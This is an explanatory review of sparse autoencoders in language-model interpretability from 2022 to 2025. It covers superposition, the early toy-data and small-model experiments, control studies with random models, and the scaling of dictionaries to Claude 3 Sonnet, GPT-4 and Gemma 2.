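# Sparse autoencoders in interpretability, 2022 to 2025: proposal, scaling and doubts

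## The problem of superposition and the proposal of December 2022

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can recognise, such as legal language or the full stop after "Dr". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, showed in December 2022 that it worked on artificial data. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were training very large SAEs on their own models, and in 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after disappointing comparisons with simpler tools.

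### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. The list at any one point in the network is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, researchers mostly read activations from the MLP layers and the residual stream. An MLP layer is a block of neurons, each of which outputs one number. The residual stream is the running sum that carries information from layer to layer.

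The obvious way to study an MLP layer is to take each neuron, collect the passages on which its activation is high, and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works, especially in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else. In language models, the passages often have nothing obvious in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing monosemantic.

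One explanation is superposition. Its standard statement is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic. The paper starts from the idea that a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input that matters to the network's computation, as a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A list of 256 numbers can hold at most 256 features if their directions must all be at right angles to each other.

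An activation space can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions need only be almost at right angles. The number of directions that fit then grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product (a measure of overlap, 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle) of about 1/16, positive or negative. So an active feature also registers weakly along the directions of many others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference from a few features does little harm, and the network can filter it out by ignoring small values, but interference from hundreds at once would obscure the signal.

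Sparsity matters because if only a handful of features are active at a time, most of the possible interference between features never happens. Most concepts are absent from most text. A given token rarely has anything to do with Harry Potter, German grammar or medieval law. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had long known that squeezing a long list of numbers into a shorter one normally destroys information, but that the long list can often be recovered if nearly all its entries are zero.

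Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would do this by training tiny ones to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks stored more features than they had dimensions only when they had a final step, known as a ReLU, that sets negative values to zero.

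Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can occur without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the layer has no more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also raises this possibility. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, so the case against neurons as a unit of study is weaker than most people assumed in 2022.

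Still, if superposition is real, it is an obstacle to getting a complete list of a model's features. Safety researchers badly want such a list because it would let them begin to argue that a model lacks some kind of harmful mechanism. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways forward: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. The second leaves the model's performance unchanged, and researchers had already studied the same problem as sparse coding. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, had learned sparse codes for natural images that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) covered codes with more elements than the input has dimensions.

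### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers c:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights with one row for each entry of c, and b is a list of learned offsets. Each entry of c is the activity of one *latent*, the unit that an SAE learns. A latent may or may not match a feature of the model, and much of the later argument about SAEs is over how often it does. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

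x̂ = Dc

Each column of D is a direction, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of those directions weighted by the latents' activity. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. (Many later versions add an offset to the decoder as well.)

Training adjusts W, b and D over millions of activations so as to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by λ. Neither term specifies which concepts the latents should represent.

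Without the penalty, an SAE with two latents per neuron could use one for the neuron's positive values and the other for its negative values. It would copy every activation perfectly, and we would learn nothing. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the number of active latents, known as L0, but this number changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't optimize it directly. The L1 penalty is a workable substitute, although it also shrinks the latents' values. The directions in D usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

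A small example shows what the encoder can do and where it fails. Three features lie in a plane, with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. Elhage and colleagues give this layout as the best one for three equally important and equally sparse features. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction and sets negative values to zero, with no offsets.

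If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the input is 2d₁ and the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns exactly 2d₁, so the feature is recovered even though three features share two dimensions.

When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the input is d₁ + d₂. Its dot product with d₁ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, with d₂ it is also 0.5, and with d₃ it is −1, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents are active, but at half their true values. Doubling the decoder's directions would correct the reconstruction in this case but make it wrong in the previous one. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and the input is zero, so the encoder produces the same code as it does when no features are active. In hundreds of dimensions the overlaps are much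 smaller and the errors grow more gradually as more features become active, but the cause is the same. The method therefore needs few features to be active at once.

### The toy-data experiment

None of this guarantees that training will find the right directions, because a dictionary with a low loss might still consist of the wrong ones. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this at Conjecture in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report that they released quickly and unpolished so that others could build on it.

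"Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders" tested the method on synthetic activations whose true features were known. The researchers drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, so there were twice as many features as dimensions. They built each data point by adding about five of these directions, at strengths between 0 and 1, and made some features more common than others. They then trained SAEs on the sums alone and compared the learned dictionaries with the original 512 directions.

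The Conjecture team measured success by the mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, they found the closest direction in the dictionary and took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the directions coincide. They then averaged these cosines over all the true features. The score does not depend on the order in which the SAE learns features, or on whether the dictionary contains duplicate or surplus directions. The team listed the insensitivity to duplicates as a weakness.

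To their "slight surprise", the method worked. With a dictionary of the right size, any L1 coefficient from about 0.03 to 0.3 gave good recovery. Recovery stayed nearly complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size, so the true size doesn't have to be known exactly in advance. They also found that when the L1 coefficient was too low, an SAE could reconstruct the data well but learn the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error alone is poor evidence that an SAE has found real features.

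In June 2023 other researchers repeated the toy-data experiments and released their code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. The result is solid, but the test was easy. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For 5 active features out of 512, this is about 23 dimensions, ignoring a constant factor, and the toy data had 256. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), three of four newer SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features when there were 32 times as many features as dimensions and some features were much rarer than others.

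### A real model, and a worrying number

With a real language model there is no answer key, so the team needed signs of success that don't depend on one. They came up with three. Dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input, began to appear in the toy data once the dictionary was larger than the true number of features or the penalty was too high. Good settings also showed up as a flat stretch in both parts of the loss as the penalty rose. And dictionaries of different sizes ought to agree with each other if they have found the truth, on the reasoning that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. (That last argument has a hole in it. A dictionary that is too small, and has learned only the most common features, would agree with the larger ones too.)

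The Conjecture team then trained a six-layer transformer of 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text and applied SAEs to its MLP activations. The signs of how many features the model had were inconsistent. The loss fell sharply at around 1,000 latents and levelled off at around 32,000. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so SAEs of different sizes mostly learned different latents. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 latents, had no dead ones. Taken at face value, this meant the model had more than 100,000 features, over 400 for every dimension of its residual stream.

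They asked readers to take this with "a very heavy pinch of salt" and gave a long list of other explanations. The SAEs might have needed more training. Real activations might contain noise that the toy data lacked, or have a far higher ratio of features to dimensions. The most awkward possibility was that real features have no single fixed direction, in which case there would be no true dictionary to recover.

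Their SAEs were already many times larger than the MLP layers under study. They warned that if the ratio held or grew, extracting the features of the largest models might take more compute than training them, which made building models without superposition look more attractive.

### The update and the retrospective

In April 2023 the same three researchers posted slides titled *Minor sparse coding update* on their work from that January and February. They had increased the number of features in the toy data to eight times the number of dimensions and switched to a much smaller language model, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions and MLP layers of 64 neurons. The plots for the toy data and the language model now looked much more alike. The researchers suspected that severely undertrained SAEs had caused the earlier mismatch, and very tentatively estimated that one layer had between 512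 and 1,024 features.

Sharkey and colleagues estimated that about 600 of these were easy to label. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters, and another to the 9 in dates of the form 19xx. But in the random sample of 31 latents in their slides, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and some of the others are plainly mixtures, such as one for the word "parking" and the token "Im". They had not yet compared the latents with single neurons or random directions, though they planned to, so it is hard to know how impressive 600 is.

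Sharkey wrote a retrospective after two other groups had taken up the method in 2023. He thought the Conjecture report had probably saved the field between a few days and four months, and he was happy with that. He regretted printing the figure of 100,000, because he felt that many people had read too much into it despite its qualifications. He thought it would have been better to leave out the number or the language-model results altogether. He also called it "pretty silly" to have divided the L1 penalty by the size of the dictionary. That made the penalty weaker as dictionaries grew, which probably explains at least part of the report's finding that larger dictionaries need larger coefficients.

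His most serious reservation was that SAEs probably don't learn the features that matter most to how the network functions, but instead find separable directions in the activations, which may be more fine-grained than the units the network works with. The loss gives some reason to take this seriously, because it rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations using few features and doesn't depend on what the later layers do with those activations.

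## First results on small language models in 2023, and later controls

In autumn 2023 two groups ran the comparisons that Conjecture had only planned to run on real language models. A team that included Lee Sharkey published in September, and Anthropic followed in October. Both groups also edited latents and measured the effect on the model's output.

### Scoring latents automatically

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, named for their parameter counts. They worked mainly on the residual stream, which is 512 numbers wide in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Training an SAE took under an hour on one graphics processor, but each SAE had far more latents than anyone could examine by hand. To grade how interpretable the latents were, they used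 a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had devised for neurons.

GPT-4 receives five 64-token fragments on which a latent is highly active, with the activation marked on each token, and writes a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then uses only this description to predict the latent's activation on every token of ten new fragments, five with high activation and five random. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Among the first five latents in layer 1, the description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means it did not help predict the activations.

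Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions of greatest variation, and ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. In the early layers the latents scored far higher than all four. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the latents' advantage was minimal. The team suggested, plausibly but without testing it, that late latents may be easier to describe by what they make the model write next, which GPT-4 wasn't shown.

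Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions as the SAE closed only a small part of the gap in interpretability scores. This control was needed because a latent is off most of the time, whereas a PCA direction is on for about half of all inputs, and that alone might make latents easier to describe. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so a good score doesn't show that an SAE has undone superposition.

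### Changing Bob to Vanessa

The patching experiment tested whether latents could isolate one piece of behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The team ran Pythia-410M on a second version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the latents' activity at one layer. They then ran the original sentence and, at each token, changed the activation x to

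x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) dⱼ

where cⱼ is latent j's activity on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ its activity on the Vanessa sentence, and dⱼ its direction. The sum covers only the latents chosen for editing. A search procedure ranked the latents by how much each edit helped, averaged over 50 examples, and the team measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence.

In layer 11, editing SAE latents brought the model's output equally close to the target output with fewer and smaller edits than editing PCA directions did. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage came partly from sparsity. But PCA is a fairly weak baseline, since it isn't designed to separate concepts. The experiment also covered only one task and left out ICA, the strongest alternative to SAEs in the scoring test.

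The reconstructions were poor by later standards. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty) from 25 to 40. MLP layers were harder still. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons.

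### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had more success with an MLP layer by using a much smaller model and far more data. Their transformer had one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, compared with at most 50 million for Cunningham and colleagues. They also periodically reset dead latents to represent activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

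They had also tried to build models without superposition, an alternative that had appealed to Conjecture, but had given up. Neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. A toy case shows why. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

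The best-documented latent in the main dictionary responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Over 40 million tokens, its activity correlated at 0.74 with a separate score for how strongly a token suggests Arabic script. It misses some cases, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fires instead.

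Bricken and colleagues then removed the latent's contribution from the MLP activations and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only predictions that improved were for punctuation shared with other scripts. No single neuron matches the latent. The closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

The team also trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first latent's. Across the dictionary, the median correlation with the best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is good evidence that the latents aren't accidents of one training run, although matches are easier to find between models with the same design and training data.

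"Towards Monosemanticity" chose the Arabic latent and three others for this kind of study partly because a computer can easily identify the text they respond to. To judge more typical latents, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, since many neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it rests on one rater, 162 latents and neurons in all, and a sample that left out the 460 latents (11% of the dictionary) that were dead or almost never active.

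To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This increased the model's loss by 21% of the amount that setting the layer to zero did. They reported this as 79% of the loss recovered, and their largest dictionary reached 94.5%. OpenAI researchers later objected that this kind of score makes an SAE look better than it is. Bricken and colleagues themselves advised taking the figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of features, so that each further percentage point would need more latents than the last. They also suspected that some polysemanticity remained at low activations, where their descriptions fitted less well, and not every latent that contributes to the 79% can be interpreted by a person.

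### Feature splitting

Anthropic trained dictionaries of different sizes and found that where a small one has a single latent, a larger one often has several more specific latents. The team called this feature splitting. The clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

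Of the three latents, one activates mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent makes the model less likely to predict another digit next, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings it activates on and found ordinary text. Researchers would probably not have thought to look for that distinction, so finding it shows an advantage of a method that doesn't require them to specify in advance what to look for.

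Latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so splitting doesn't form a neat tree. Bricken and colleagues hypothesized that a model has clusters of very similar features, and that a small dictionary combines each cluster into one latent, while a larger one distinguishes more of the features within it. This would help explain why Conjecture's dictionaries of different sizes had agreed so little, and why such disagreement need not count against them.

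It also makes a complete list of a model's features harder to define, because the list depends on the level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem when accuracy fell smoothly as they raised the sparsity penalty. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

### Do latents reveal the model or its data?

An SAE is trained on activations, which depend on the text as well as the model, so a latent for Arabic script might exist simply because some of the text is in Arabic. Bricken and colleagues addressed this partly by removing latents and checking how the model's predictions changed. The SAE's training doesn't use the model's output, so if removing a latent damages only the predictions one would expect, the model must be using that latent's direction.

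The other was a control in which the researchers shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps the individual numbers but destroys what the model has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on parts of code or mathematical text that seemed arbitrary to the researchers. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

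Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on a much larger scale, with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with several randomized versions, including the original models before training. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used only the description to judge whether each latent was active on marked tokens. In the largest model, latents from the trained and random versions scored about the same. As a check, the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the resulting latents scored near chance.

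This is mostly compatible with Anthropic's result. The random models' latents again responded largely to single tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", and a latent for one word scores well because it is very easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and those layers were the only place Heap and colleagues found latents that both responded to many tokens and were well described. They also found a wider gap in scores between trained and random versions of the smaller models, which fits Anthropic's experience with a one-layer transformer.

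The mathematics makes it less surprising that random models do so well. If an activation x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The result is still a sparse sum with the same z, only with different directions. Words are sparse to begin with, so a random layer can pass that sparsity on without having learned anything. (Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.)

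A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. SAEs may still find learned structure, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim otherwise. The best evidence they discuss that SAEs do find it comes from chess. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, unlike words, needn't be sparse in the input. If so, chess is a fairer test of whether SAEs can find learned structure, but a poor guide to how far to trust scores on language.

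### Random parts inside the SAE

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They began with artificial data in which 3,200 features share 100 dimensions and about 20 are active at a time. By the compressed-sensing rule of thumb, recovery takes about 101 dimensions, so this test is much closer to the limit than Conjecture's was. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the features and found little beyond the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. The failures therefore depend heavily on the SAE's design and on how rare the features are.

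Artificial data can't settle how well SAEs do on a real language model. For that, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two open models from Google and Meta, alongside three handicapped versions. One had decoder directions fixed at random values. Another had decoder directions that could move only a limited way from their random start, to a cosine similarity of no less than 0.8. The last had random encoder directions, so that training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

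| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most useful latent, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French. The causal editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5.

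Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the version with limited movement. That version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, while with a random encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. "Near random" also understates how much the limited-movement version can learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a chosen feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. This version's encoder is also free to learn, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is what an interpretability score measures.

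The criticism is still serious. Tightening the limit to a cosine of 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, and a random encoder achieved well over half of the trained SAE's improvement over doing nothing. With more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Across the two models, fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed the handicapped versions in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, but in only 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs", and propose that anyone introducing a new SAE design should also train the same three baselines.

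## Scaling to Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma in 2024

The language models in the 2023 experiments were tiny, and nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a model that people used. Three companies spent much of 2024 testing this. In a progress update that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models and basic research on SAEs as its two main goals. Anthropic was the first of the three to report on a large commercial model.

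### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

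Dead latents became a serious problem as the dictionaries grew. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million working latents, roughly a third of its total.

Many of the working latents were far more abstract than those from the one-layer model of 2023. The best known responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including those in Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the SAEs only on text. In automated scoring, 100 randomly chosen latents were significantly more interpretable than 100 randomly chosen neurons.

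Some latents also corresponded to steps in a calculation. To complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", a model has to get from the player to Los Angeles, then to California and then to Sacramento. The team switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much less likely "Sacramento" became. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so it would have been easy to miss in a list ranked by activation. Switching latents off gives better evidence that the model uses them than any interpretability score does, though Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked".

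### Steering Claude

The team also steered the model by holding chosen latents at fixed values while it ran. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This is vivid evidence that the direction is related to the bridge, but it reveals little about the latent's role in Claude's ordinary behaviour, where the latent never gets near that value.

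The work on the code-error latent was more thorough. This latent was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function that adds two numbers. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. With the latent at three times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message for code that had no bug. With it at minus five times the maximum, Claude predicted that the faulty code would output 3, the correct sum of the inputs 1 and 2. When the team added the symbol that invites another line of code, Claude rewrote the function without the bug, although this last result was sensitive to the details of the prompt. (A latent's activity is never negative in normal use, so these settings are artificial too.)

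Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, flattery, power-seeking, insecure code and biological weapons, and steering with several of them changed Claude's behaviour as expected. They warned readers not to infer much from this, because a model trained on many stories about liars will have some representation of lying whether or not it lies. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful.

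They also made a small comparison with a method that needs less compute. For a few concepts, they took the examples they had used to find the latent and subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. Steering with the resulting direction failed in most cases, even where steering with the latent had worked. The test was hard for this method because it had only a handful of examples per concept, and the team left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

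### Replacing the L1 penalty

Anthropic's SAEs still used the L1 penalty, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their results. The penalty makes active latents come out too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose that a latent's correct value is 2 and the penalty has a weight of 1. Training then looks for the value x that minimises

(2 − x)² + x

The total is lowest at x = 1.5, where it is 1.75. At the correct value, x = 2, the total is 2, so the SAE does better on its training objective with an incorrect value. More generally, the value that minimizes the total is the correct one minus half the penalty's weight. The penalty is meant to set weak latents to zero, and here it does so for those whose correct value is below 0.5, but it also lowers every stronger latent by 0.5.

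In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that correcting the values after training isn't enough, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Their solution, developed at DeepMind, was the Gated SAE, which splits the encoder's work in two. One part decides whether each latent is on, and the other estimates how strong it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the on-off decision, so it no longer pulls down the strengths.

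Like L0, an on-off switch changes in jumps, which gradient-based training can't handle. The penalty therefore acts on the number that the switch compares with zero, and an extra loss term trains these numbers to reconstruct the activations well on their own. The two parts add few parameters because they share one direction per latent and differ only in scale and offset. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well. Training them took up to 50% more compute, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% larger dictionaries to make the comparison fair.

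In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI replaced the penalty with the TopK design, which lets researchers set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning a penalty weight. To check for shrinkage, they froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. For ordinary SAEs, these values tended to be higher than the encoder's, but TopK showed no such bias. One drawback of TopK is that it gives a full stop as many active latents as a word with a complicated meaning.

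DeepMind's next design, JumpReLU, lets the number vary. It gives each latent a learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

A ReLU can set weak signals to zero only by subtracting an offset from every signal. With an offset of 0.5, it turns 0.4 into 0 but also turns 2 into 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 turns 0.4 into 0 and leaves 2 unchanged. The training loss penalises the number of active latents (L0) directly, using an approximate gradient to handle the jumps. A Gated SAE whose two parts share directions is a JumpReLU SAE trained in a different way.

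These designs solved the problem they were meant to, but the latents didn't become much easier to understand. In a blind study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated latents scored only 0.13 higher than ordinary ones on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepMind later compared Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and found little difference in interpretability, whether people or language models did the scoring.

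### Sixteen million latents in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without countermeasures. To reduce the number of dead latents, the team initialized each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction. They also added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed, so that they could become active again.

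The team also found smooth scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a result improves with size or compute. For GPT-4, the best reconstruction error for a given budget was about

0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of what OpenAI spent training GPT-4, and an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. Ten times more compute reduces the second term by about 18%. The first term doesn't shrink at all, so on this formula about 9% of the variance would stay unexplained at any budget. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise or other structure that a sparse sum can't capture, which was also one of Conjecture's worries in 2022. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

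To test how much of GPT-4 the SAE captured, the team replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure Anthropic had used in 2023, which compares this rise in loss with the rise from setting the activations to zero.

Zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything the earlier layers have computed, which raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the SAE is 2.18. The SAE then recovers 9.82 of the 10 points that zeroing adds, or 98.2%. But language models improve so slowly with compute that lowering the loss by 0.18 can take ten times as much training. The compute comparison is much more informative because it measures the damage against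 differences between working models.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, acknowledged that many latents were still hard to interpret. Some had no clear pattern, and others also activated on text unrelated to their usual concept. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, the researchers described each latent by simple word patterns, predicted its activity from these descriptions and ran the model with the predicted values in place of the real ones. At best, this beat a model that predicts each token only from the one before it, but it lost most of the performance that the SAE itself had preserved. Richer descriptions would probably do better, since these patterns can't express an idea like sarcasm.

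### Gemma Scope

Outside researchers could do little with SAEs for Claude or GPT-4, because they had no access to the models' activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions and three layers of the 27-billion version. Each layer of the two smaller models has separate SAEs for the residual stream, the MLP output and the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens.

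Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of them probably duplicates. Including versions with different sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. DeepMind used over 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and stored about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations, which few university groups could have afforded.

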